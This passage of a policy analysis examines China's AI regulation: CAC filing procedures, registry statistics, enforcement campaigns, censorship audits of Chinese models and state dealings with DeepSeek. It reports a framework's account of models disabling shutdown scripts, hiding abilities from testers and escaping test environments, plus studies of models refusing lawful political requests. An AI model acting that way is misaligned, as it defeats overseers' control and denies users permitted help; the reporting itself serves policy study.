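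For the model filing, the start-up submits a file to the provincial branch of the CAC, here Zhejiang's. The file contains an application form, the safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the data-labelling rules, the keyword list and the test questions. Provincial officials examine the file and can test the model themselves before the CAC in Beijing completes the review. The start-up also makes the algorithm filing through the online system. If it had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, it could usually have used the lighter application registration instead of the model filing.

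Officials have 30 working days, or about six weeks, to handle an algorithm filing, counted from when they receive the materials. If they take the full period to find the file incomplete, a second attempt could bring the total to 12 weeks or more. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the model filing, and developers generally have to allow several months. Once the service opens, the start-up displays its filing number, reports illegal content to officials and repeats its in-house safety assessment after every important update.

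The procedure is stricter than the text of Article 17 suggests. The article requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and the algorithm rules allow a company to file after its service has launched. The CAC has turned these duties into something close to a licence. The same text could support a looser system, so it is a poor guide on its own to how strong the power to block a release is. Only the registry and the enforcement records can show how many services have passed and what happens to those that don't file.

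DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and MiniMax are also listed among the organizations that drafted the standard, alongside police and cybersecurity institutes. Officials need the companies' expertise, and working together gives them some informal knowledge of what developers can do, but it also lets companies help decide how hard the test will be. The American researchers who translated the standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

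By the end of the process, officials know a good deal about how the chatbot responds and where its data came from, but much less about how capable it is. The standard doesn't require the company to report how much compute it used, and none of the 31 risks concerns whether a model could break into computer networks, resist being switched off or speed up AI research. A model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could pass if it gave acceptable answers to the test questions.

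### Training runs and in-house models

Now suppose the Hangzhou start-up has a second, stronger model and keeps it for its own engineers. Article 2 exempts this model as long as the public has no access to it. The company has no service to assess, and the app stores have nothing to check. The heaviest penalty in the Interim Measures themselves is suspension of a service, so officials can't use it to stop a training run.

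None of the three sets of rules requires a company to announce a training run beforehand or report what the finished model can do. But once the company applies to open the model to the public, Article 7 covers the data it has already used in pre-training, the long first stage of training, and inspectors can ask where those data came from and how the algorithm works.

It isn't always clear when a model has reached the public. The Interim Measures treat access through a programmable interface, which lets customers connect their own software to a model, as a way of providing a service. But they don't define "the public", so a developer that gave access to a handful of business partners might argue that it was still exempt. Open weights are a harder case, because someone who downloads a model and runs it at home isn't clearly using the developer's service. A company that published weights without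 running a chatbot in China could plausibly argue that the Interim Measures didn't apply, though the filing duty for technical supporters in the deep synthesis provisions might still apply to it. The texts don't settle the question, which is a problem for regulators because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Other laws narrow the gap. Since December 2023, national rules on ethics review in science and technology have required extra scrutiny of some research, including the development of algorithm models that can mobilize public opinion, which could cover large language models. Institutions must register such projects with the government. But a committee that the institution usually appoints itself does the first review, and it assesses ethics rather than the size of a training run. Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) that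 the industry ministry was still organizing trials of AI ethics review in several cities in August 2026, so the practice is probably uneven.

The state's general security powers go further. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work, and a laboratory would find it very hard to refuse a request made under it. This weakens the argument that the exemption puts in-house models beyond the state's reach. But a power to request information doesn't oblige laboratories to report models unprompted, so officials have to suspect that a model exists and know enough about it to ask the right questions. An intelligence officer with a tip about one laboratory could probably find out what it was doing. A government that had promised another country to find every large training run would need laboratories to report without being asked.

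The same difference affects the power to stop a training run. Chinese officials who found a run alarming would be unlikely to give up just because no article of the Interim Measures covered it. They could threaten the developer's public services, or call the company and tell it to stop. But they would be improvising, because no published procedure specifies when a company must stop a run or which agency decides.

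### Rules, guidance and plans since 2025

The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law have the most legal force of the domestic changes since late 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and brought AI into that law for the first time. The state is to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. This provision states policy and doesn't oblige any company to report a training run.

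The higher fines in the same amendments have a more practical effect. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, officials impose penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other laws. The Cybersecurity Law's maximum fine for the most serious breaches is now 10 million yuan, 100 times the ceiling in the 2022 algorithm rules. A fine that large would hurt a small start-up but not a company the size of Alibaba, which has more to fear from having a service suspended.

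Officials have been bolder in their guidance. Guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, came out in May 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition in three years, followed in September. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

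The framework's preface warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people might fail to foresee or control where this leads. A later passage describes models that have disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems. Much of this could happen inside a company before any launch. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic researchers' warnings about losing control of AI drew attention in China that month.

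The framework also includes safety guidelines for the research and development of models, the stage that the Interim Measures exempt. But a developer that ignores them breaks no law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the framework as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company even though it isn't mandatory. That may be enough to make developers comply if they need the CAC's goodwill at their next filing, but it gives regulators less leverage over a company with no launch planned.

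Much would depend on how officials grade the risks. The framework proposes grading them by a system's use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its application, among other things. If scale counted most, an in-house research model with a few hundred users would look harmless even if it were the most capable system in the country.

Even the testing of AI services offered to the public is unfinished. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs experts to test regularly for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. The standard for chatbots already tells companies to filter their data and look for backdoors, so his call for testing suggests that their own checks aren't enough. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework,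 describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks inside laboratories would close much of the gap, but only if the law let inspectors in before launch.

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, spoke at a press conference about planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and planned safety standards for AI systems. The standards would run from development to deployment and would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to a digest of press reports in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports give neither a text nor a date. Standards that cover development could require companies to tell officials about unreleased models, but they might not. The existing standard for chatbots already covers development in a sense,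 since it sets out how companies should filter data and train for safety, and a new standard could simply add more rules of that kind.

A general AI law would be a better place for a binding duty, but it has been slow to arrive. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the NDRC promised in July to speed it up, and the NDRC made a similar promise about a comprehensive law in November. Later that month, the National Data Administration sought comments on 12 draft measures for the data AI companies use to train and run their models. Guangming Online's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) describes provisions on data ownership, payment for data, liability and the risks of AI output. The measures might help officials learn more about what goes into a model, but they are still a draft, and their main purpose is to make more data available.

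The European Union's AI Act gives the authorities early warning by requiring a provider to notify them within two weeks once its general-purpose model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or once the provider knows that it will. The 100-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example would cross that threshold on about day 29, so the company would have to report by about day 43 at the latest. None of China's three sets of AI rules contains such a threshold.

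Beijing could add one fairly quickly. The CAC and its partner agencies turned the April 2023 draft into the Interim Measures in 90 days, and the measures took effect 36 days later. The departments that wrote the research exemption could presumably remove it themselves, without waiting for the AI law.

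## What the filing registry and enforcement records show

Every two months the CAC announces how many services have completed the model filing and how many applications local offices have registered. It also reports on some of the companies it punishes.

### The running totals

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the model filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 ten months earlier. Figures for the months in between come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a Digital Policy Alert update in May, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The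 April totals below are sums.

| Period | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

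Filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations rose faster, from about 28 a month to 52. They overtook filings in July and August 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 133 registrations and 124 filings for those two months.

The CAC completed roughly three filings per working day in September and October. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate officials have to rely on the standard tests and are unlikely to spend weeks probing one unusual model.

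The totals include only the services that passed. The CAC's notices give no figures for refusals, withdrawals or pending filings, so the 1,245 could be nearly all the services submitted or a small fraction of them. The totals are therefore a poor measure of the power to block a release.

In July, seven AI services that run on phones completed the filing, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. Two of the world's largest phone makers evidently didn't think they could offer these features in China without filing. The CAC now counts phone services separately, and in its latest notice it also singles out one service that imitates human companionship, a type that got its own rules in July. Both categories describe how people use a service, not how capable the model is.

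### Who files

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has made the most detailed use of the registry. *China's AI Landscape* analyses more than 6,000 records from two datasets, running to November 2025. The first covers generative AI services, including models that a company trained or fine-tuned itself and products that use someone else's model unchanged. The second covers filings under the deep synthesis rules, where a company lists each function separately, such as generating a video or a voice. Qian used it to see what the major developers were building, and left out recommendation algorithms.

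The CAC had counted only 1,183 filings and registrations by the end of 2025, so most of the 6,000 records must describe functions rather than models. Qian built the services dataset partly on earlier work by the consultancy Trivium China and warns that both datasets may have gaps and errors.

Private companies have dominated in developing and deploying models since 2023. These companies include Alibaba, the tutoring company TAL and the American carmaker Tesla. State bodies have become more active but are still secondary. China Mobile had three models in the registry, China Telecom had five and the computer group Inspur had seven. Some universities and public laboratories build general-purpose models, but more of them build models for a single narrow task. For example, Tongji University's civil engineers made CivilGPT, and a government information centre in Guangxi made a model for legal cooperation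 with South-East Asia. State-controlled banks had deployed seven customer-service assistants, and public hospitals had deployed five medical ones.

Qian concludes that Chinese AI is closer to a free-for-all than to a central plan. The data are better evidence for a free-for-all than against a central plan, because a private company can still build what officials ask it to build. A smaller problem is that counting entries gives a bank's helpdesk the same weight as DeepSeek, but weighting by importance would hardly change the result, since the leading developers are private too.

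The variety of the filings is better evidence against central direction. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on general text models, while Alibaba favoured shopping and Tencent favoured entertainment. All four of the largest technology companies offered virtual humans, which are popular as presenters in livestream sales. A planner whose priority was a race to AGI would probably not have asked all four for these. But the filings cover products, and a company could sell virtual presenters while its best researchers worked on a state assignment. Qian also notices that a cluster of developers entered the registry in mid-2023 and thinks the state may have coordinated it, but offers no further evidence.

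A merger might not appear in the registry either. If DeepSeek and Moonshot pooled their researchers, their existing entries would not change, and the joint laboratory would not have to file anything until it offered the public something new.

### Why cities pay for filings

Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80% of the models developed and deployed, and the top three for more than 60%. Qian connects this partly to local government payments. Dozens of cities in these regions pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025.

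The rewards can't be the main reason for the concentration, because the industry itself is just as concentrated. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimates that five regions hold over 80% of China's AI industry by value, according to the trade digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). These are Qian's five regions, with Shandong in place of Jiangsu.

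But the rewards do inflate the count. If a company can adapt someone else's open model and get it through the tests for 1 million yuan, it makes a profit in a district that pays 2 million, even if nobody uses the service. Xuhui's reward is worth about $715,000, more than the roughly $535,000 MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Rewards also tempt companies to move to whichever city pays most, which changes where services are registered without adding to the national total.

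The registry count includes many adaptations of existing models. Of the 201 models filed in Beijing by early January 2026, developers had built 92 independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from models already in the registry, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). If the whole country had the same mix, about 570 of the 1,245 services filed by October would have been built independently. Even that would be a very generous estimate of the number of serious developers, since a small model for a single industry can count as independent.

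The city government also advertised its share of the national total as 30%, and local officials clearly treat the number of filings as a measure of performance. The city's 201 models were 27% of the CAC's year-end figure, so the city may have used an older total.

Local governments also compete on speed. According to Qian, review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for a product that deploys an existing one. By February 2026, Beijing had cut its average to two months and was giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Provincial offices that examine models therefore work alongside city and district governments that want as many models as possible to pass. This probably makes refusals rarer, though the CAC in Beijing still completes the review.

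The financial rewards make the registry a bad measure of innovation, but they also help the regulator by giving small companies that might have ignored the filing procedure a reason to file. This makes the registry a more complete list of who is offering what.

### One entry for every DeepSeek model

The registry's main weakness for a government trying to follow the frontier is that it lists families of models rather than individual models. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share one entry. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, and the registry lists them under three names, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

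In early 2025, the registry showed who had made DeepSeek's model, where, and roughly when it passed its first review. None of that changed when R1 came out in January. R1's effect appeared in other companies' filings, and an official relying on the registry alone would not have noticed it until spring. Deployments of existing models surged about three months after the release and newly developed models about six months after, which fits the time that reviews take.

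Each entry's file contains more information than the public list, including the developer's safety tests, but it describes the model that the company first submitted. Qian finds that the authorities intended developers to refile under the deep synthesis rules when they updated their models, but only a few did so, in 2022 and 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, when the list already had 1,112 services. Developers may report updates to officials in other ways, but hardly any of those updates appear in the registry.

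The registry also leaves out military work, services offered only abroad, and models that companies use only internally. Foreign analysts can't see military projects in the registry, but the Chinese state presumably knows about its own. Anyone with an account, including a Chinese official, can use a service for foreign customers. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own engineers may be invisible to both foreign analysts and the Chinese state.

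Officials have other ways to find out. During a campaign in 2026, the CAC's Zhejiang office, whose territory includes DeepSeek and Alibaba, visited or consulted major local platforms individually and gave each its own compliance advice. Earlier that year, it had looked at the safety of training data and had companies run frequent repeat tests. An alert official could learn a good deal from such contact about what a laboratory was working on. But the inspectors were there to check filters and internal controls, and the published accounts mention no questions about unreleased models or the size of training runs.

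### What the regulator punishes

Labelling rules have led to the most prominent penalties. Since September 2025, China has required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, covers cases from late 2025 involving missing labels and the use of AI to impersonate people in livestream sales. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the stricter enforcement of 2026 to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

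ByteDance was the biggest developer found in breach. On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced that inspectors had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina), and Maoxiang (Catbox), where users talk to virtual characters (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The regulator found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026).

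Officials summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem and issued warnings. They also penalized those responsible, but Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) notes that the CAC gave no details. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the penalties reached individuals as well as the platforms. The case shows that the CAC is willing to publicly embarrass one of the country's most important AI companies. It is weaker evidence that the CAC would shut down such a company's main service, since the reported measures did not include suspension and ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, wasn't among the three products.

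The CAC also began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications in April. Xinhua reported the results of the first phase in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and those of the second in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| | First phase, to early July | Second phase, to early September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Failure to file or register, weak filtering, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
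| Websites, apps and other AI products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalized | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

These are the regulator's figures for its own work, and they don't show how much it missed. The 14,000 products in the first phase are nearly nine times the 1,586 filings and registrations completed by the end of June. Many of these products were probably minor, because the figure includes AI agents, and one platform can host thousands of those. Xinhua doesn't say how many had failed to file, but the CAC put that offence first on its list more than two and a half years after the Interim Measures took effect, so unfiled services were presumably common.

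A small company can evidently launch without permission, at least for a time. Doing so has become riskier because Huawei's app store added a check for filings and labels during the campaign. New registrations then more than tripled, from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October. The campaign may have pushed existing apps to register, but a boom in apps built on other companies' models could also explain the increase.

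None of the published cases concerns a dangerous capability. The examples from the second phase fell into seven types, including vulgar remakes of classic novels, faked disaster footage, celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, disturbing cartoons aimed at children and accounts run by bots. Only one type involved AI services themselves, namely those offering agents with sexual or otherwise harmful content. Operators who refused to fix the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

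The campaign came closest to addressing a dangerous capability in computer security. In the first phase, officials acted against poisoned training data and had nine open-source datasets taken down. Xinhua also praises MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, but this was a company's precaution against misuse by its customers, and nobody punished MiniMax for having a model that could write a virus.

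The regulator chooses its published examples as warnings to the public, so the list is a poor guide to what happens in private. Officials could have privately told a laboratory to hold back a model that was too good at hacking. A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that the standard tests don't cover such abilities, so the CAC would usually have to learn about a dangerous model from its developer or another user.

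## What tests of Chinese models reveal about state control

The registry lists the services that passed the CAC's review, but not what their developers changed to pass. Researchers have studied this indirectly, by asking the finished models political questions and comparing their answers with those of foreign models.

### The model and the software around it

A company can train a chatbot's model to avoid a subject, which puts the restriction in the weights. It can also add separate software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them privately gets the model without that software. If the downloaded model still avoids the subject, the restriction comes from its training. If it answers freely while the official app refuses, the restriction comes from the added software.

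DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has both kinds of restriction. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of R1 through DeepSeek's official interface on 646 politically sensitive topics, all but two of them in Chinese, and 20 harmless ones. In some cases the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The message almost certainly came from a separate filter, because a language model would write a refusal in sentences. Filters also affect people outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes real-time censorship in three Chinese chatbots, tested in simplified Chinese through accounts set to New York.

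In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1's weights carry restrictions of their own. They gathered questions about China from Reddit and Twitter, added others written by GPT-4o, and removed any that three American models treated as unsafe. From the rest they kept the roughly 10,030 English questions that R1 avoided. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China (97.3% of cases) or a refusal (2.7%). When they translated the questions, R1 avoided 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

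Naseh and colleagues chose those questions because R1 avoided them, so the questions can't be used to estimate how often R1 avoids politics in general. Their second set is better for this, with 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 avoided every question in 66 of those categories.

DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on about 800,000 samples from R1. These avoided at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. They may slant their answers in ways this count would miss, but nobody stopped DeepSeek from releasing models that respond to nearly everything its flagship won't. Officials may never have tested the smaller models, or may have cared much more about the app that people in China use.

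### Orders or censored text

A restriction in a model's weights came from training, but that doesn't show that anyone ordered it. Censors have been removing material from the Chinese internet for decades, so a model trained on what remains could reproduce the gaps and the official phrases even if its developer did nothing to add them. Such a restriction would be evidence of state control over the internet but would reveal very little about control over AI developers.

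Comparing R1 with V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek built it from, helps separate the two explanations. Both learned from the same basic text, yet V3 avoided only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. DeepSeek therefore probably added most of the restriction in R1's later training. The figures exaggerate the difference, since almost any model would look open on questions chosen because R1 avoided them. But the missing reasoning also suggests later training was responsible, because a model that knew little about a subject would be more likely to reason its way to a poor answer.

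Very little training is enough to produce this behaviour. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores hardly changed. This makes deliberate censorship easy, but a few dozen stock answers could have the same effect if they got into the training data by accident.

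Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to separate the explanations by comparing four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (three versions of GPT and two of Llama 2). They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in Chinese and, except for Ernie Bot, in English. In Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model's rate exceeded 2.8%.

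The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese text were the whole cause, the difference between languages should be far larger. On 30 less sensitive questions that Pan and Xu singled out, the Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones. That counts against the idea that Chinese models are just weaker or that their customers want something different.

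The comparison with the 30 milder subjects is weaker evidence against censored training text as the cause, because Beijing lets people discuss those subjects and a censored internet covers them best. The language test has a similar weakness, because a model can apply in English what it learned in Chinese. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and because they used APIs, they couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a model's weights or from a separate filter.

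ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often. This fits with the rules having changed what companies did, but it is a single model, and its university origins might explain its openness just as well.

Some wrong answers seem to come from a model's ignorance rather than obedience to the state. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, an error that officials presumably hadn't requested. Ignorance can also distort counts of refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) warns that a model can appear to refuse when it has only said that it doesn't know who somebody is.

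In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by changing only the place names in a request. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (two GPT models, Claude and Gemini). The table gives refusal rates for requests in English.

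| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi drew up a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do the same for Chinese cities, recommending official channels instead. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in *support* of a government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. Research on Chinese social media has likewise found that censors worry more about people organizing than about people complaining.

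The American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, although Chinese regulators had no role in training them. If the Chinese models would have shown a similar gap without state control, about 39 percentage points of their 62-point gap remain to be explained. This subtraction is rough, but it shows why the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to Beijing.

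Liu and colleagues say they can't tell what caused the pattern. Developers may have been overcautious because the rules are vague and mistakes have serious consequences, general safety training may have affected how the models handle political topics, or the training text may have been responsible. They also counted blocks by outside filters as refusals, so some of the 86.1% may not come from the models.

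Comparing a model's answers across languages doesn't show why it follows the Party line. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how often models repeat the Party's talking points. In late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. On an earlier set of questions, CAISI put DeepSeek V3.1 at 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This pattern could come from censored Chinese training text or from a developer training its model mainly to satisfy Chinese inspectors. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse for outright refusals, where the China gap was 42 points smaller in Chinese. This is partly because the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with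 2% in English.

The clearest sign of an order comes from the CAC's own report on a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. The report credits BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and the security company 360 with improving its software for blocking political content. Officials had evidently pressed companies about training data as well as filters. Censored training text can therefore result from an order to a developer, so the two explanations are harder to separate than the tests allow for.

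### Petitions and hacking

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to attack a simulated company network, although its predecessor was reluctant to help with a petition. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the attack test, which was run jointly by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. On average, K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps. In one of ten attempts it completed all 32, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models did considerably better.

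The contrast matches the official standard for chatbots, which covers political content but not hacking ability. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the contrast doesn't show how Chinese safeguards compare with American ones.

Moonshot published its assessment of another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, shortly before releasing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed during training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

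*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot then compared the released model with a version whose training data still included the removed material. Each had three attempts at taking control of real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws. The released model succeeded in 81% of the tasks and the other version in 90.5%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but the released model was still far better at hacking than K3, which scored 33.3% on the same test.

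It is unknown whether any official asked Moonshot to do this. Neither Constantin nor Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, mentions a request. Moonshot says it did this because it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of what hacking models can do.

Moonshot had other reasons to look careful. A week earlier, Beijing had proposed export rules covering AI hacking tools, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The proposed rules alone are unlikely to have led Moonshot to remove the data, because it had to do so before it finished training the model. Officials could have warned the company in advance. But Moonshot itself reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, which would be odd if officials had set a common limit for open models.

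Without evidence that Beijing requested it, this is an example of a company limiting its own model rather than of the state directing a developer's technical work.

### What a refusal costs a developer

Audits of political answers support the view that the CAC can block a release, but only indirectly. They show developers restricting their models in the way the pre-launch tests require, as one would expect from companies that think the CAC would otherwise turn them down, but none records a finished model that officials held back. Refusal rates between 10% and 60% also suggest that each company decides for itself how much restriction is enough. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found similar variation when they compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The Chinese models divided into those aimed at domestic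 users and those aimed at users abroad.

There is much less evidence of blocking for dangerous capabilities. The British and American institutes published their findings on K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so officials in Beijing could have read before the release that the model would attempt cyberattacks. The release doesn't prove that they were unable to stop it, because they may have seen no reason to intervene when the model was well behind the leading American ones.

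State direction of research would demand much more of a company than political obedience does. The Taiwan experiment needed 30 examples and left the model about as good at maths as before. A laboratory can meet a political demand like that late in training and continue its planned research. If officials told DeepSeek to stop pursuing more intelligent models and work on factory robots, the company would lose something it cares about, so its record on questions about Taiwan is a poor guide to how it would respond.

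Answers to political questions reveal even less about a merger. Models from seven competing companies under the same content rules would refuse much the same questions as models from seven teams under one manager. Similarities between rival models, such as the same unusual mistakes, might be better evidence that laboratories were sharing work. But Chinese developers publish their weights, so one company can learn from another's model without officials bringing them together.

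## How the state deals with DeepSeek and Alibaba

The CAC's rules apply to every developer, but the party-state also deals with companies individually, as it has with DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek was a small, self-funded laboratory, little known outside the industry before January 2025, and it received state money only after it had succeeded. Alibaba was already one of the country's largest companies when officials curbed it in 2020 and 2021. In 2025, Xi Jinping publicly welcomed its founder back.

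### DeepSeek before it took outside money

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune at High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades by algorithm. DeepSeek began as the fund's AI unit and became a company in July 2023. High-Flyer was its only source of funding until April 2026, according to TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their export in 2022, so DeepSeek didn't need the state for computing power either. 陈 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* that many people in the Chinese industry thought this independence explained DeepSeek's success, because no investor was pressing it for revenue.

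Officials had noticed DeepSeek by 20 January 2025, the day it released R1. Liang spent part of that day at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the government's draft annual work report. Liang's invitation must have gone out before R1 alarmed investors in American technology shares, so somebody near the premier already thought he was worth hearing. But the meeting concerned economic policy, and there is no public sign that officials had tested R1 or knew how good it was. On 17 February Liang also attended Xi's meeting with the heads of private companies.

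The attention seems to have brought restrictions. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff and that officials in Zhejiang were vetting investors who wanted to meet the company. The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. It isn't clear how much of this was the state's idea, because nobody has published an order and a company worried about losing engineers to foreign rivals might also keep their passports.

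DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips was a better test of state direction. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that after R1's success officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips rather than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend chips for running finished models, and missed the model's planned May launch.

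If the sources were right, officials persuaded a leading laboratory to change its technical plans, which set it back by months. The officials apparently didn't make it persist after the chips failed. DeepSeek may have wanted the experiment to work anyway, since it couldn't count on always being able to buy Nvidia chips. The law professor Angela Zhang notes in The Wire China that DeepSeek's V4 model, previewed in April 2026, has reportedly been adapted to run on Ascend chips. But running a finished model is easier than training one. During DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in spring 2026, Liang reportedly told investors that AI development relied on Nvidia chips. That remark comes from a leaked transcript that Bloomberg couldn't verify, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

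### The June 2026 deal and the state's votes

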